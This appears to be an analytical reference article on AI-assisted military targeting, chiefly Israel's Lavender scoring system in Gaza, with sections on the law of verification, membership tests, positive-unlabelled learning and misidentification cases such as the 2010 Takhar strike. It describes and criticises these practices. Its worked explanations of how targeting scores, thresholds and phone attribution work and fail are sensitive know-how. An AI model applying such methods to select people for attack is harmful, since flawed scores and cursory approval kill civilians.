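# Automated targeting decisions in military intelligence: verification at scale and human oversight

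## What must be verified before a person is attacked

Automated targeting is the use of software to find, identify or choose the people and places that an armed force attacks. The hardest cases involve attacking a particular man at a particular address while he is inside. Before he is attacked, intelligence staff have to establish that he is a lawful target and that their identifying details for him are right. This is usually called verification. People did it by hand while the lists of names were short. Israeli intelligence officers say software took over much of it in the Gaza war that began in October 2023, though the Israeli military denies important parts of their account.

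### Four checks on one man

Much of what outsiders know about the manual procedure comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Israeli outlet Local Call based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. In earlier wars, an officer who wanted to kill a Hamas commander in his home first had to complete an "incrimination", the Israeli military's word for building the case that a person is a target. The officer cross-checked the evidence that the man was a senior member of the armed wing, found out where he lived, and obtained his contact details. Finally, the officer had to know in real time that the man was at home. Staff could do this for each target because the list had only a few dozen names.

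The military does not dispute that such a procedure exists. In its reply to +972 Magazine, it said that software helps officers "in the process of incrimination" and insisted that an analyst still examines every target independently. The magazine's account shows that officers took care, but it gives no figure for how often the old procedure picked the wrong man.

Membership comes first because the attack has no legal basis without it. If this check produces a false positive, a person wrongly flagged as a member, doing the remaining checks well only makes his death more certain. Under the old Israeli practice, this check also required officers to show that the man was senior. Killing someone at home often meant killing his family too, and the army reserved such attacks for commanders to stay within the law on civilian harm.

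An attack on a person's home relies on having the right address. If the address is out of date or belongs to someone else with the same name, the bomb hits a household with no connection to the case.

Staff use the communications check to establish which phone is his. This matters a great deal when they locate a man by following his phone. Human Rights Watch argues that a phone is a poor proxy for its owner, particularly in a conflict zone, where people may change numbers and devices at short notice. If the man has given his phone to his brother, staff who follow the phone will find the brother.

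Officers must also verify that the target is inside the home. If he is not, the strike kills whoever is there and leaves him alive. +972 Magazine reports that this happened on several occasions in Gaza, usually at night, because officers did not verify in real time that the target was inside.

All four checks have to be right. Suppose, for illustration, that staff get each one right 95% of the time and that errors are independent. The chance that all four are right is then 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so almost one strike in five would rest on at least one error.

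In practice, errors tend to occur together, which raises the 81% slightly but creates a worse problem. If a militant gives his phone to his brother, its call history still links it to the armed group, it stays overnight at the brother's address, and it registers an arrival when the brother comes home. The phone passes every check, but the person carrying it is the wrong man. Cross-checking protects people only if the evidence comes from sources that could contradict each other, such as an informant or a drone camera alongside the phone records.

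### What the law requires

The legal starting point is the principle of distinction, which requires parties to a conflict to tell civilians from fighters at all times and to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. The International Court of Justice has called this a "cardinal principle" (Andersin 2025, *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that in wars against non-state groups, attackers may target fighters, and may target civilians only while those civilians take a direct part in the hostilities.

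An attacker who never checks cannot distinguish civilians from lawful targets, so a duty to verify follows almost automatically from the duty to distinguish. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out this duty. Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not a civilian and that the treaty does not otherwise forbid the attack. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong.

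Many states, including Britain and Germany, take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. Those circumstances include how much time and how many staff are available to review the information. But if commanders decide to attack thousands of people within weeks, they create the shortage of time that would then excuse cursory checks.

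It is hard to see why a shortage the attacker created should lower the standard, and there is some authority for the view that it should not. Under the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, planners must call for more information if they have even slight doubt. The same trade-off arose in the Kosovo war in 1999, when NATO aircrew, flying high to limit the risk to themselves, bombed a column of refugees they mistook for a military convoy. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal concluded that flying lower would have made the mistake less likely.

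If doubt remains after everyone has checked, the person counts as a civilian under Article 50 of the Protocol. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for houses, schools and places of worship. No treaty attaches a number to doubt, which becomes a practical problem once a computer expresses suspicion as a number. Human Rights Watch objects that scoring a whole population creates presumptions about who is a military objective, when the law presumes that people are civilians. This objection is strong if a score is enough to move someone onto a strike list, but much weaker if analysts use the score only to decide whose file to open.

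Neither Israel nor the United States has ratified the Protocol, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. Distinction still binds them as customary law, the rules that states accept through practice whether or not they have signed a treaty. A 1976 US Air Force pamphlet already contained the verification duty in the Protocol's words. The presumption of civilian status is less firmly established as custom. American officials disputed it for decades, until the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual in 2023 to require commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

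Even when a target is lawful, an attack must be proportionate. Attackers may not go ahead if they expect civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no fixed ratio for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, so armies set ceilings on civilian deaths. Peter Gersten, an American general who served as a deputy commander in the war against Islamic State, said in a 2021 interview cited by +972 Magazine that the ceiling was 30 civilian deaths for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. Such a ceiling determines who must approve a strike, but a strike that stays under it can still be excessive.

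Proportionality also requires the attacker to consider who else is in the building, which none of the four checks covers. He must find out what he feasibly can about them and weigh their likely deaths against the value of killing the target, which may be small if the target is a junior fighter. Andersin considers it unlikely to be lawful to bomb an entire family without first verifying that each member was taking part in hostilities. This slightly overstates the rule, because a strike can be legal even if the relatives are not lawful targets.

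### Who counts as a member

A state's army keeps records of its members, and its soldiers wear uniforms. Membership in an armed group may be informal, secret or hard to separate from family ties, and lawyers disagree about how involved a person must be to count as a member whom an enemy may kill on sight.

The Red Cross gives a narrower answer. Its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) limits membership to people with a "continuous combat function", meaning that their lasting role in the group is to take a direct part in the fighting. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) summarises the position as holding that someone who takes up such a role in effect becomes a combatant and forfeits his civilian status. Everyone else stays a civilian and loses protection only while committing specific hostile acts. An act qualifies if it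 is likely to cause military harm or hurt protected people, it causes that harm directly, and its purpose is to help one side against the other.

Krebsbach contrasts this with the US Department of Defense's approach in its Law of War Manual. In the Department's view, belonging to a hostile armed group is enough by itself to justify attacking a person, whatever their job. A person may belong formally, by swearing an oath or holding a rank, or functionally, by following the group's orders and doing the kind of work for it that soldiers do for a state.

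An armed wing's payroll clerk may hold a rank and answer to a commander without ever having gone on an operation. Under the Red Cross test, he is a civilian with a support job, much like a civilian employee of a state's army, and nobody may target him for doing that job. Under the American test, he is a formal member, and an attacker who respects proportionality may kill him even when he is off duty.

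The best argument for the American side is that the enemy may attack a uniformed pay clerk in a state's army, so a guerrilla force's clerk should be no safer. Kenneth Watkin, a former head of the Canadian military's legal branch, has made this criticism of the Red Cross guidance. The reply is that the state's clerk wears a uniform and appears on a roster, while outsiders usually have to infer the guerrilla clerk's membership from fragments of information. Under a wider definition of membership, those fragments will fit more drivers, donors and relatives. Both arguments seem partly right, and the choice between the tests depends partly on how good the attacker's information is.

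This legal disagreement matters in practice because the definition determines what counts as a mistake. If staff put a hundred names on a list and thirty of them are clerks of this kind, the list is 30% wrong under one test and entirely correct under the other. An intelligence source who spoke to +972 Magazine raised the same problem when he asked whether a man who draws no Hamas salary but "helps them with all sorts of things" is an operative.

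### The 2006 targeted killings judgment

Israel's Supreme Court addressed the quality of evidence in December 2006, in *Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel*, a challenge to the state's policy of killing suspected militants in the West Bank and Gaza. The judges declined to rule the policy always lawful or always unlawful. They treated militants as civilians who lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. Andersin cites the judgment as accepting this rule as customary law. The judges read "as long as" broadly, so that a committed member of a militant organisation does not regain immunity while resting between attacks. But they did not count general logistical and financial support as direct participation, so the ruling would probably have protected the ledger clerk.

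The court held that before an attack, the army needs well-founded and thoroughly verified information about who the person is and what he has been doing. The army bears a heavy burden of proof, and if there is doubt, it needs to check carefully before anyone fires. If troops can arrest the man instead without undue risk, they should. After the attack, a thorough and independent investigation must examine whether the army identified the right person and the circumstances in which it attacked him.

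Investigators can test an identification only if someone recorded the grounds for it. If an officer's file contains an informant's report and two intercepted calls, they can check each one. With machine learning, where a program derives its own rules from examples, the grounds may be much harder to recover. Andersin warns that war crimes investigators may be unable to trace a recommendation back to its causes.

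### Recommending a target and attacking one

Most of the software discussed here is decision support systems, which find, rank or recommend targets but do not themselves release a weapon. One example is Lavender, the Israeli program that scores Gaza's residents for their resemblance to known militants. An autonomous weapon, once someone has switched it on, selects a target and attacks it with no further human decision, as a loitering drone does when it picks out and strikes radar stations on its own. A program that prints a list of names is not an autonomous weapon, even if officers use the list to kill people.

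In Andersin's analysis, an officer who receives a targeting recommendation still has to make the legal assessment, because neither a ranking nor a face match can settle a person's status under the laws of war. That status depends on context and on the person's intentions. Andersin borrows an example from Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, in which somebody has to distinguish a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes.

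A system has a human in the loop if it does nothing until a person approves, and a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and may stop it. A decision support system has a human in the loop almost by definition, so the label can be more reassuring than it should be. Approval is nominal if the person lacks the time, information or authority to refuse, but on paper it looks the same as approval by an analyst who spent a day on the file.

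The main dispute is over how much of the decision to hand to software. Supporters of automation argue that a large war leaves too few trained people to examine every name, and that a machine with a known error rate may do better than tired or vengeful soldiers. Others want machines to search for and propose targets, with each attack decided by a person who has real power to refuse. Opponents argue that armies should not automate decisions to attack people at all, because statistical resemblance cannot establish that a particular person is a lawful target, and hurried human approval does not fix that.

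## How software decides who belongs to an armed group

Lavender automates the check of whether someone belongs to an armed group. According to the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, Israel's army stopped reserving attacks on homes for senior commanders after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and made every operative of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever his rank. The army had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and did not know who they were, so it turned to Lavender to identify them.

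The program predates the policy; a Washington Post investigation from late 2024, which drew on interviews with more than a dozen people, dates its development to 2020. The officers told +972 Magazine that the program was only an auxiliary tool until about two weeks into the war, when the army checked a sample of its results by hand and then let staff adopt its lists wholesale. On these accounts, officers' reliance on the output was the main thing that changed in October 2023.

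### From surveillance data to a score

The software uses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Sophia Goodfriend, who interviewed Israeli intelligence veterans for the London Review of Books in 2024, lists drone and satellite imagery, location records, social media posts, and transcripts of phone calls, texts and encrypted messages. Programs search these data for patterns in where and when a person went, whom he talked to and how often.

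Much of the data starts as Arabic speech, which software has to turn into text before another program can compare it. In a 2021 JNS interview, *‘There is no target that cannot be cracked. Period.’*, a deputy commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, said speech-to-text software let him pick the most valuable items out of millions. He said another thousand linguists could not have done this.

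Two former senior officers told the Washington Post about an internal audit which found that some Arabic-language tools missed important slang. Hamas operatives often said "batikh", or watermelon, when they meant a bomb, and the software could not distinguish this from talk about fruit. The newspaper does not link the audited tools to Lavender. If Lavender did use their output, a misunderstood conversation would have entered a person's record before any scoring began, and an officer who saw only the final score would have seen no sign of the error.

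Software can also analyse the sound of a call. Ynet's *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* relays a New York Times report that Israeli intelligence used AI-enhanced audio analysis to locate Ibrahim Biari, who commanded Hamas's Jabaliya battalion. This task differed from Lavender's because the army already knew who Biari was and needed only to find him.

Intelligence staff train Lavender on data about known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The program identifies characteristics the operatives share, which engineers call features. A resident with several of these features gets a high membership score.

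*The Human-Machine Team* (Y.S, 2021) gives examples of features that, according to +972 Magazine, include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing mobile phone every few months and changing address frequently. Y.S is the pen name of Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200 in February 2021. He expected people to choose the first features and the machine to find others by itself, until there were hundreds or thousands.

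The book is a proposal rather than a manual, and it never names Lavender. When Y.S. describes a "targets machine", his main example is Hezbollah rocket launchers hidden in Lebanese towns, which are military objects regardless of who owns them. It is harder to tell from sensor data whether a man belongs to an armed group. Still, three people familiar with the Israeli systems told the Washington Post that the same kinds of feature raised a person's score in Lavender. They also listed a feature that the other accounts leave out, being named in Hamas's own files.

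A man's name in a captured Hamas document is fairly direct evidence about him, while a new phone is only circumstantial evidence. If a program adds both into one score, two men can get the same total from evidence of very different quality.

Circumstantial features can also lose their predictive value when a war starts. Suppose that in peacetime 60% of militants and 10% of other residents replace their phones every few months. A recent change of phone then multiplies the odds that someone is a militant by six. If bombing and displacement lead 60% of the other residents to change phones as well, the feature no longer helps identify militants, but a program trained on the old data still multiplies the odds by six. One of the officers said that Palestinians change phones "all the time" in war, and the same must be true of addresses in a territory where the fighting displaced almost everyone.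 Engineers can fix this by retraining the program on newer data if someone notices the problem.

An officer identified only as Col. Yoav, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, described the whole sequence in a lecture at Tel Aviv University in February 2023. The Jerusalem Post quoted him as saying that his staff start with "original subgroups", work out their close circle of personal connections, calculate relevant features, rank the results and set thresholds. Intelligence officers then give feedback, which the engineers use to improve the algorithm. According to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, the starting list consists of people the army has already incriminated. Yoav said the system finds "dangerous people" from that list within seconds, a job that once took hundreds of investigators weeks. He credited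 his unit's digital methods with helping to produce 200 new targets during the fighting of May 2021.

The search starts with known members and works outwards through their contacts, so people rarely come under suspicion unless they know a militant. This is sensible if the aim is to find a hidden cell, but it puts militants' brothers, neighbours and colleagues at a disadvantage compared with strangers.

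Lavender reportedly gives almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant, and officers choose the threshold above which someone becomes a potential target. B., a senior officer who used the system, told +972 Magazine that on days when the army ran short of targets, it attacked at a lower threshold.

To rank people, a program only needs to give likelier members higher scores, so a score of 80 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of membership. The score can be read as a probability only if someone has confirmed that about 80 of every 100 people who score 80 are members. That would be particularly hard to confirm for Lavender because of the way such a system appears to learn.

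### Learning from a list of members only

Human Rights Watch identifies the technique Yoav described in his lecture as positive-unlabelled learning. The organisation believes his tool was either Lavender or another program built on the same technology, so Lavender probably, but not certainly, uses this technique.

A spam filter learns from messages that people have marked as spam and messages they have marked as fine. An army looking for militants has a list of people it believes to be members, but it rarely has a matching list of people it has investigated and cleared. Everyone else is unlabelled, and this group includes both civilians and members whom nobody has found yet. The program can therefore learn how likely a person with certain features is to be on the army's list, but it cannot learn directly how likely that person is to be a member.

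A simple relation connects the two. A person gets onto an accurate list if he is a member and the army has found him. If the army has found a share c of all members, and its chance of finding a member does not depend on what kind of member he is, then:

chance of being on the list = chance of being a member × c

Dividing the program's output by c, the share of members the army has already identified, gives the chance of membership. Suppose 1,000 residents share a certain pattern of calls and movements, and 800 of them are members. The army has identified a quarter of all members, so c is 0.25 and 200 of the 800 are on its list. Because 200 of the 1,000 residents are listed, the program gives anyone with this pattern an output of 0.2. Dividing 0.2 by 0.25 gives 0.8, the actual share of members among these residents, so an output that looks low can point to someone who is very probably a member.

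The army does not know c, because calculating it requires the total number of members, including those staff have never identified. If staff have found half the members rather than a quarter, the same output of 0.2 means a membership chance of only 0.4, and the person is more likely than not a civilian. Engineers can estimate c by keeping some known members out of the training data and averaging the program's outputs for them. But this works only if no civilian resembles a member in the data, and in that case members would be easy to find anyway.

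A wrong value of c does not change anyone's place in the ranking, because every output is divided by the same number. An army that wants only the names at the top can ignore c, but it then cannot tell from the scores alone what share of those names are members and has to investigate a sample to find out.

A more serious failure occurs when the listed members are not typical of the rest. Suppose commanders make up a tenth of an armed group, and the army has identified 70% of them but only 20% of the foot soldiers. It has then identified a quarter of all members (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.25). Suppose also that half the people who fit the commander-like pattern in the data are commanders, and the other half are civilians who also phone many officials. Of the people who fit the foot-soldier pattern, 90% are foot soldiers.

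| Pattern in the data | True chance of membership | Share of such members on the list | Program's output | Output divided by 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander-like | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 1.40 |
| Foot-soldier-like | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

The program ranks civilians with many contacts above foot soldiers, so a threshold of 0.3 would flag all of those civilians and miss all the foot soldiers. The corrected figure of 1.40 cannot be a probability and should alert an engineer that something is wrong, but an army that uses only the ranking never calculates it.

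Lavender may have had this problem. If Israel did not routinely track junior operatives before the war, its list of known members presumably over-represented senior ones, and the successes Yoav described in his lecture also included a missile squad commander. Yet the army used the program mostly to find junior operatives. Hamas's own files may, however, have supplied the names of many ordinary fighters, which would have made the list more representative. Outsiders cannot tell which effect was larger without seeing the training list.

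Human Rights Watch concludes that the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" and is not an adequate basis for identifying lawful targets. This slightly overstates the mathematical problem. The assumption about c is a guess, but an army can test the results by having analysts investigate a random sample of flagged people from scratch. The organisation's stronger objection is that the program's criteria come from patterns in the data and not from the laws of war. Even a perfectly trained program finds people who resemble those on a list, and whether they are lawful targets depends on who was on that list.

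The officers' feedback that Yoav mentioned could help, since each flagged person whom an analyst investigates and clears becomes an example of a non-member for the program to learn from. But analysts give this feedback mostly on people the program has flagged, so the feedback does little to reveal members the program has missed. And if analysts approve names without investigating them, and engineers treat approval as confirmation, the program's mistakes become new training examples.

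### Who was on the list of known members

The calculations so far assume that everyone on the army's list is a member. But a source who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. He said the team also used data on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

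Correcting for members the team has not found magnifies the effect of false labels like these. Suppose 1,000 civil defence workers have similar patterns of communication and none is a fighter, but the team has put 100 of them on the list. The program gives an output of 0.1 for anyone with that pattern. If engineers then divide by 0.25 to account for undiscovered members, the output quadruples to a 40% chance of membership, even though none of the workers is a member.

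The harm extends beyond civil defence staff. The source worried most that the program would learn to treat a civilian style of communication as suspicious and then apply that standard to the whole population. Someone who coordinates food deliveries, for example, might call the same offices at the same hours as a rescue worker.

This account of the training data comes from one anonymous person, but B., a user of the system, described results consistent with it. He said the army at times defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the machine then "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". He thought it was a shame to waste bombs on them, because they helped the Hamas government but didn't really endanger soldiers.

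The definition of a member and the score threshold have different effects, though B. spoke of them almost as one thing. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known members less closely. Widening the definition changes which people the program treats as members in the first place, so a policeman can score high enough to pass even a strict threshold because he closely resembles other policemen. B. said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak and that the total kept changing with where the army set the bar, so 37,000 is a poor estimate of the size of Hamas's military wing.

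Unlike the payroll clerk whose status is disputed in the legal debate, a civil defence worker employed by the Hamas-run government does not work for an armed wing. He should not count as a member under either the Red Cross or the American test unless he also has a role in the fighting force. Israeli military law allows the army to ban associations on broad grounds, and in the West Bank the army has outlawed Palestinian human rights organisations as terrorist groups. Human Rights Watch warns that if the people who trained Lavender used similarly broad definitions, the system's output would contain the same bias.

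The list apparently had no age limit either. One source said operatives are normally over 17, but that this "was not a condition" and that Lavender marked some minors.

Some of the reported errors are unrelated to the definition of membership. Lavender flagged residents who had the same name and nickname as an operative, which suggests that staff or software had attached one man's records to another man's file. Cleaning up the training list would not prevent that. Lavender also flagged militants' relatives, whose calls and contacts naturally overlap with the militants' own. It flagged people using a device that had once belonged to an operative, because a mistake about who was using the phone affected the membership score.

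People can also leave an armed group, so correctly matching someone to a stored record does not establish that he is still a member. One officer asked whether a man who had left Hamas still counted as an operative. In the Washington Post, a soldier described facial recognition software that compared photographs of people in their homes with stored images of Hamas members. He said the matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers were concerned that nobody was confirming that these people were still active.

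### What the sources can establish

+972 Magazine identifies several of its six anonymous officers only by a single letter. All six served in the army during the Gaza war and were directly involved in using AI to generate targets. They are good witnesses to the orders they received and how their own rooms worked, but most of them probably knew less about how engineers built the program.

Four of the six officers supported the figure of about 37,000 marked people, while one gave the account of civil defence workers in the training data. At least two defended using the system, so the group does not seem united in opposing it. B. said he had come forward partly because he thought the bombing policy endangered Israelis in the long run.

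Later reporting supports this outline. Three people described Lavender's scoring to the Washington Post, and Goodfriend wrote in the London Review of Books that her interviewees had confirmed its wide use in Gaza. But some of the same people may have spoken to more than one journalist, so there could be fewer independent witnesses than there appear to be. Secrecy makes this impossible to rule out. One soldier spoke to the Post anonymously because Israeli law makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission.

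The officers' accounts are also hard to reconcile on timing. One officer, E., said the army bombed junior militants in large numbers for two weeks at most, then stopped, mainly to save bombs. Yet the army reportedly did not approve the wholesale use of Lavender's lists until about two weeks into the war. Another source said that the tracking systems at first held several thousand names, including members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force, Hamas anti-tank operatives and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October, and that some weeks later, once ground troops were in Gaza, the list grew to include everyone Lavender had marked.

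If E. is right, the army stopped bombing junior suspects at about the time it began to accept Lavender's lists automatically, but if the other source is right, the heaviest use was only beginning. E. may have misremembered or known only about his own unit. Either way, the testimony is much better evidence of how the system worked than of how many people the army killed because of a score.

Outsiders cannot settle these matters by examining the program. Human Rights Watch notes that without access to Lavender nobody can fully know which data raise a person's score, and the organisation could not document when and where the army used it. It also describes the algorithm's criteria as technically impossible to scrutinise. The army's own staff may have been able to scrutinise more than this suggests, since the Washington Post reports that an analyst could double-click on a prediction and see the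 information behind it. Senior commanders had less information, because the reports that reached them did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources.

### The military's account

In April 2024 the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the description of Lavender as a system for identifying militants. The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and producing up-to-date information on the military operatives of terrorist organisations, and that it was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. The IDF also said it did not use any artificial intelligence system that identified terrorist operatives or tried to predict whether a person was a terrorist.

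In June 2024 the IDF published a longer explanation, last updated in October 2026, that describes Lavender as "a general-purpose database" that organises several existing layers of intelligence and helps analysts connect data points about operatives in Gaza (IDF, 2024). The IDF says that a person's presence in the database cannot be the sole basis for identifying him as a target. It says a trained analyst has to make the identification, an authorised intelligence officer has to approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. On the page, the IDF rejects the claim that the software selects targets autonomously, but does not repeat its April denial that it uses AI to predict who is a terrorist.

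The two sides agree that Lavender exists, that it combines information from several intelligence sources about people in Gaza, and that analysts use it when looking for members of armed groups. Both also describe human approval at some point in the process. They disagree about whether Lavender scores people and how much independent work analysts did before a name from it became a target.

Calling software a database does little to settle whether it scores people. A database can store a membership score next to a name and a phone number, and a program that calculates such scores has to keep its data somewhere. The April denial conflicts with the testimony and is hard to reconcile with what the military's own officer, Yoav, had said in public fourteen months earlier. He described a tool that his unit was "operating today", which took a list of incriminated people, found others like them and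 ranked the results. One of Goodfriend's interviewees in the London Review of Books, who became an intelligence analyst in the late 2010s, described other software that ranked West Bank civilians by their potential to carry out lone-wolf attacks.

The military might answer that Yoav was talking about a different program, or that a ranking that suggests whom to investigate is not a prediction. The first answer could be true of Lavender, but it would not justify a denial that covered every AI system the military uses. The second depends on a very narrow meaning of "predict". The evidence favours the officers' version, at least on whether the scoring technology exists.

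The disagreement over analysts' work is different, because the IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what people did. Both descriptions can be accurate if soldiers broke the rules or commanders relaxed them. The military's published definition of a human target covers members of an organised armed group, "like Hamas's military wing", and people who take a direct part in hostilities. A civil defence job alone does not meet that definition. If the training list included civil defence workers, the engineers used a broader definition of membership than analysts were supposed to apply, and analysts could have caught the difference only by examining each file properly.

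Two people told the Washington Post that the rules had once required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender, and that the army reduced this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the army's Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another person familiar with the work considered halving the checks reasonable in wartime, and objected only that "they sometimes cut all the work".

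## How a home, a phone and an entry into the home are established

Once a man's name is on the list, staff still need to find out where he lives, which phone to follow and when he is home. Their evidence is often about a building, a SIM card or a radio signal, so they must then show that it applies to him.

### The address

An army can learn where someone lives from records, such as a census, or from his phone's location history. If a phone is in the same building most nights, its owner probably sleeps there. Records identify the household but go out of date. Location history is more current, but it locates only the phone, and in a block of flats it may not show which floor the phone is on.

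The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said that everyone in Gaza had a private house they could be associated with, so the army's surveillance systems could easily and automatically link people to family homes. They gave this as one reason the army attacked suspects at home. The magazine does not explain which records or signals the systems used to make the link.

Some of the military's population data was old. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what looked like operational data in the source code of the military's public evacuation website. The population figures were consistent with a ten-year-old census, and the file listed the surnames of the largest extended families in each of 620 blocks. The data resembled material for monitoring evacuation and projecting civilian harm, but the organisation could not confirm its purpose. If staff also took addresses from records of that age, they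 would have placed many young fighters in their parents' homes, because a boy of 14 in the census would by then be 24 and might have a flat and children of his own.

Addresses go out of date much faster when people are displaced. On 13 October 2023, Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours. By the officers' account, the army began to accept Lavender's lists wholesale about a week later, so it was relying on home addresses just as a large part of the population was leaving home. The officers said that the programs for locating houses later worked less well because most houses had been destroyed and almost everyone had been displaced.

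A phone's location history can reveal a new home only after the phone has spent several nights there. A family that keeps moving may never produce a clear pattern. Meanwhile, their old house may fill with relatives or strangers who have lost their own homes.

Disputes over whether an army struck the right house predate these systems. In November 2012, an Israeli strike on a three-storey home in Gaza killed nine members of the al-Dalu family and two neighbours. The Forward's *Questions Mount on Gaza Attack That Killed Family* cites reports in Haaretz and Maariv that the army had fired at the wrong house, while Yedioth Ahronoth reported that the house was the intended target.

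### The number

A mobile network identifies a SIM card and a handset, but not the person using them. Phone attribution, which means working out who that person is, relies on indirect evidence such as the name on the contract, the user's voice, the name callers use and the people the user calls. A correct attribution can later become unreliable, because a man may share his phone with his wife, lend it to a friend, lose it or give it to his brother.

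One officer told +972 Magazine that the army used an automatic mechanism to match phone numbers to people, but that nobody could rely on it completely in a war where people lost contact with their families and gave their phones away. B., the senior officer who used Lavender, said most of the program's mistakes arose after a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man". This was his impression, and he gave no count.

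The officers said staff were required to check only that a junior suspect was male, which B. said they could tell from the voice. This check could reveal that a phone had passed to the suspect's wife, but not that it had passed to his brother.

### The Takhar strike

The fullest public account of a disputed attribution concerns an airstrike in Afghanistan, for which human analysts made the attribution from phone data. On 2 September 2010, an F-16 dropped two bombs on a six-vehicle convoy in the northern province of Takhar, and a US helicopter gunship then opened fire, according to KPBS's *FRONTLINE* (2011).

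ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, announced that it had attacked the Taliban's deputy shadow governor for Takhar, an official in the insurgents' parallel administration. It also called him a senior member of the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan, another militant group. According to the statement, published by the US military's media service DVIDS, officials had planned carefully to ensure that no civilians were present, and the strike hit only one sedan and killed or injured eight to 12 insurgents. A senior American intelligence official told The Long War Journal (2010) that the deputy governor was Mohammed Amin and that he was dead.

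Afghan officials objected immediately that the aircraft had hit an election convoy. The candidate, Abdul Wahid Khurasani, was among the wounded. He said that campaign posters clearly marked the six vehicles and that aircraft had targeted all of them, according to a New York Times report cited in The Long War Journal's *‘Taliban military commissioner’ captured in Afghan north* (2010). Counts of the dead range from eight to ten.

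Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group in Kabul, spent eight months on the case with her colleagues. She interviewed survivors, police, Afghan officials and senior officers in the special forces unit that carried out the attack. Clark (2011) concludes in *The Takhar attack* that the unit killed Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001, because it mistook him for Amin.

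The blog post emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011) quotes the parts of her report that reconstruct the unit's reasoning:

1. A detainee in American custody gave information that eventually led the unit to identify one of his relatives, Muhammad Amin, as the deputy shadow governor.
2. Analysts monitored mobile phones and mapped a cluster of people connected to the Taliban and the Uzbek movement.
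3. Amin had been calling several numbers in Kabul. Analysts came to believe that the SIM card for one of them had passed to Amin himself.
4. They believed he was now using that phone and calling himself Zabet Amanullah.

According to Clark, the man calling himself Zabet Amanullah really was Zabet Amanullah, a prominent local figure and former human rights worker who lived openly in Kabul and often appeared in the media. The analysts did not look into his biography.

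Michael Semple, a former UN official and specialist on the Taliban, says in the documentary *Kill/Capture* (Grey and Edge, 2011) that he met the real Amin after the strike that had supposedly killed him. Amin told an interviewer that Amanullah had phoned him about two days before dying and talked about the election. If so, the analysts were right that the two phones were connected, but they had mistaken the two users for one man. A conversation between the phones should have been good evidence that two people were using them. The account of the call depends on an insurgent's word, but the more important point, that Amin was still alive, also rests on Semple's identification of him.

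The American military never accepted this. Ten days after the strike it called the attack "selective, surgical and legitimate", though it could not rule out civilian casualties. US officials told Grey and Edge that Amanullah had led a double life and that his real name was Mohammad Amin. General David Petraeus, the commander in Afghanistan, said "we didn't think in this case, with respect, we knew". He cited days of continuous surveillance, which he called "the unblinking eye", and said other intelligence had confirmed it. Another official said the man had been ordering attacks and that insurgents said afterwards that the Americans had killed their target.

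Officers in the unit told Clark they had irrefutable technical evidence that the two men were the same person. When she pressed them about the existence of a real Zabet Amanullah, they said they were targeting the telephones, not tracking a name.

That reply is a large concession, because whoever held the phone would have met the description. Days of aerial surveillance can show that one man carried the phone and where he went, but not that he was Amin. The insurgents' talk is weak evidence too, since they may have repeated what they heard in the news. Recordings of the man ordering attacks would be much stronger, but no outsider has been able to test them. Clark's case seems considerably stronger because it rests on a living Amin and a dead man with a public life, both of whom other people could investigate.

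It is less clear where the analysts went wrong. Clark told Grey and Edge that she did not know whether the analysts had mixed up names or phone numbers. The mistake most likely concerned the supposed transfer of the SIM card, because the unit's own account depends on it. Clark attributes the failure more broadly to reliance on phone monitoring with almost no human intelligence to check it.

Habib Rahman, who lost five relatives in the strike, brought a case in London over the alleged role of a British policing agency in compiling the target list. Clark (2014) reports in *The Takhar Case* that the judge refused to let it proceed to judicial review.

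### The entry alert

"Where's Daddy?" is reportedly one of several Israeli programs that tracked thousands of people at once, detected when one of them was at home and alerted a targeting officer, who then marked the house for bombing. Staff copied names into it from the target lists. An officer told +972 Magazine that relatively junior personnel could decide whom to add. He said he had once added about 1,200 people "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had fallen.

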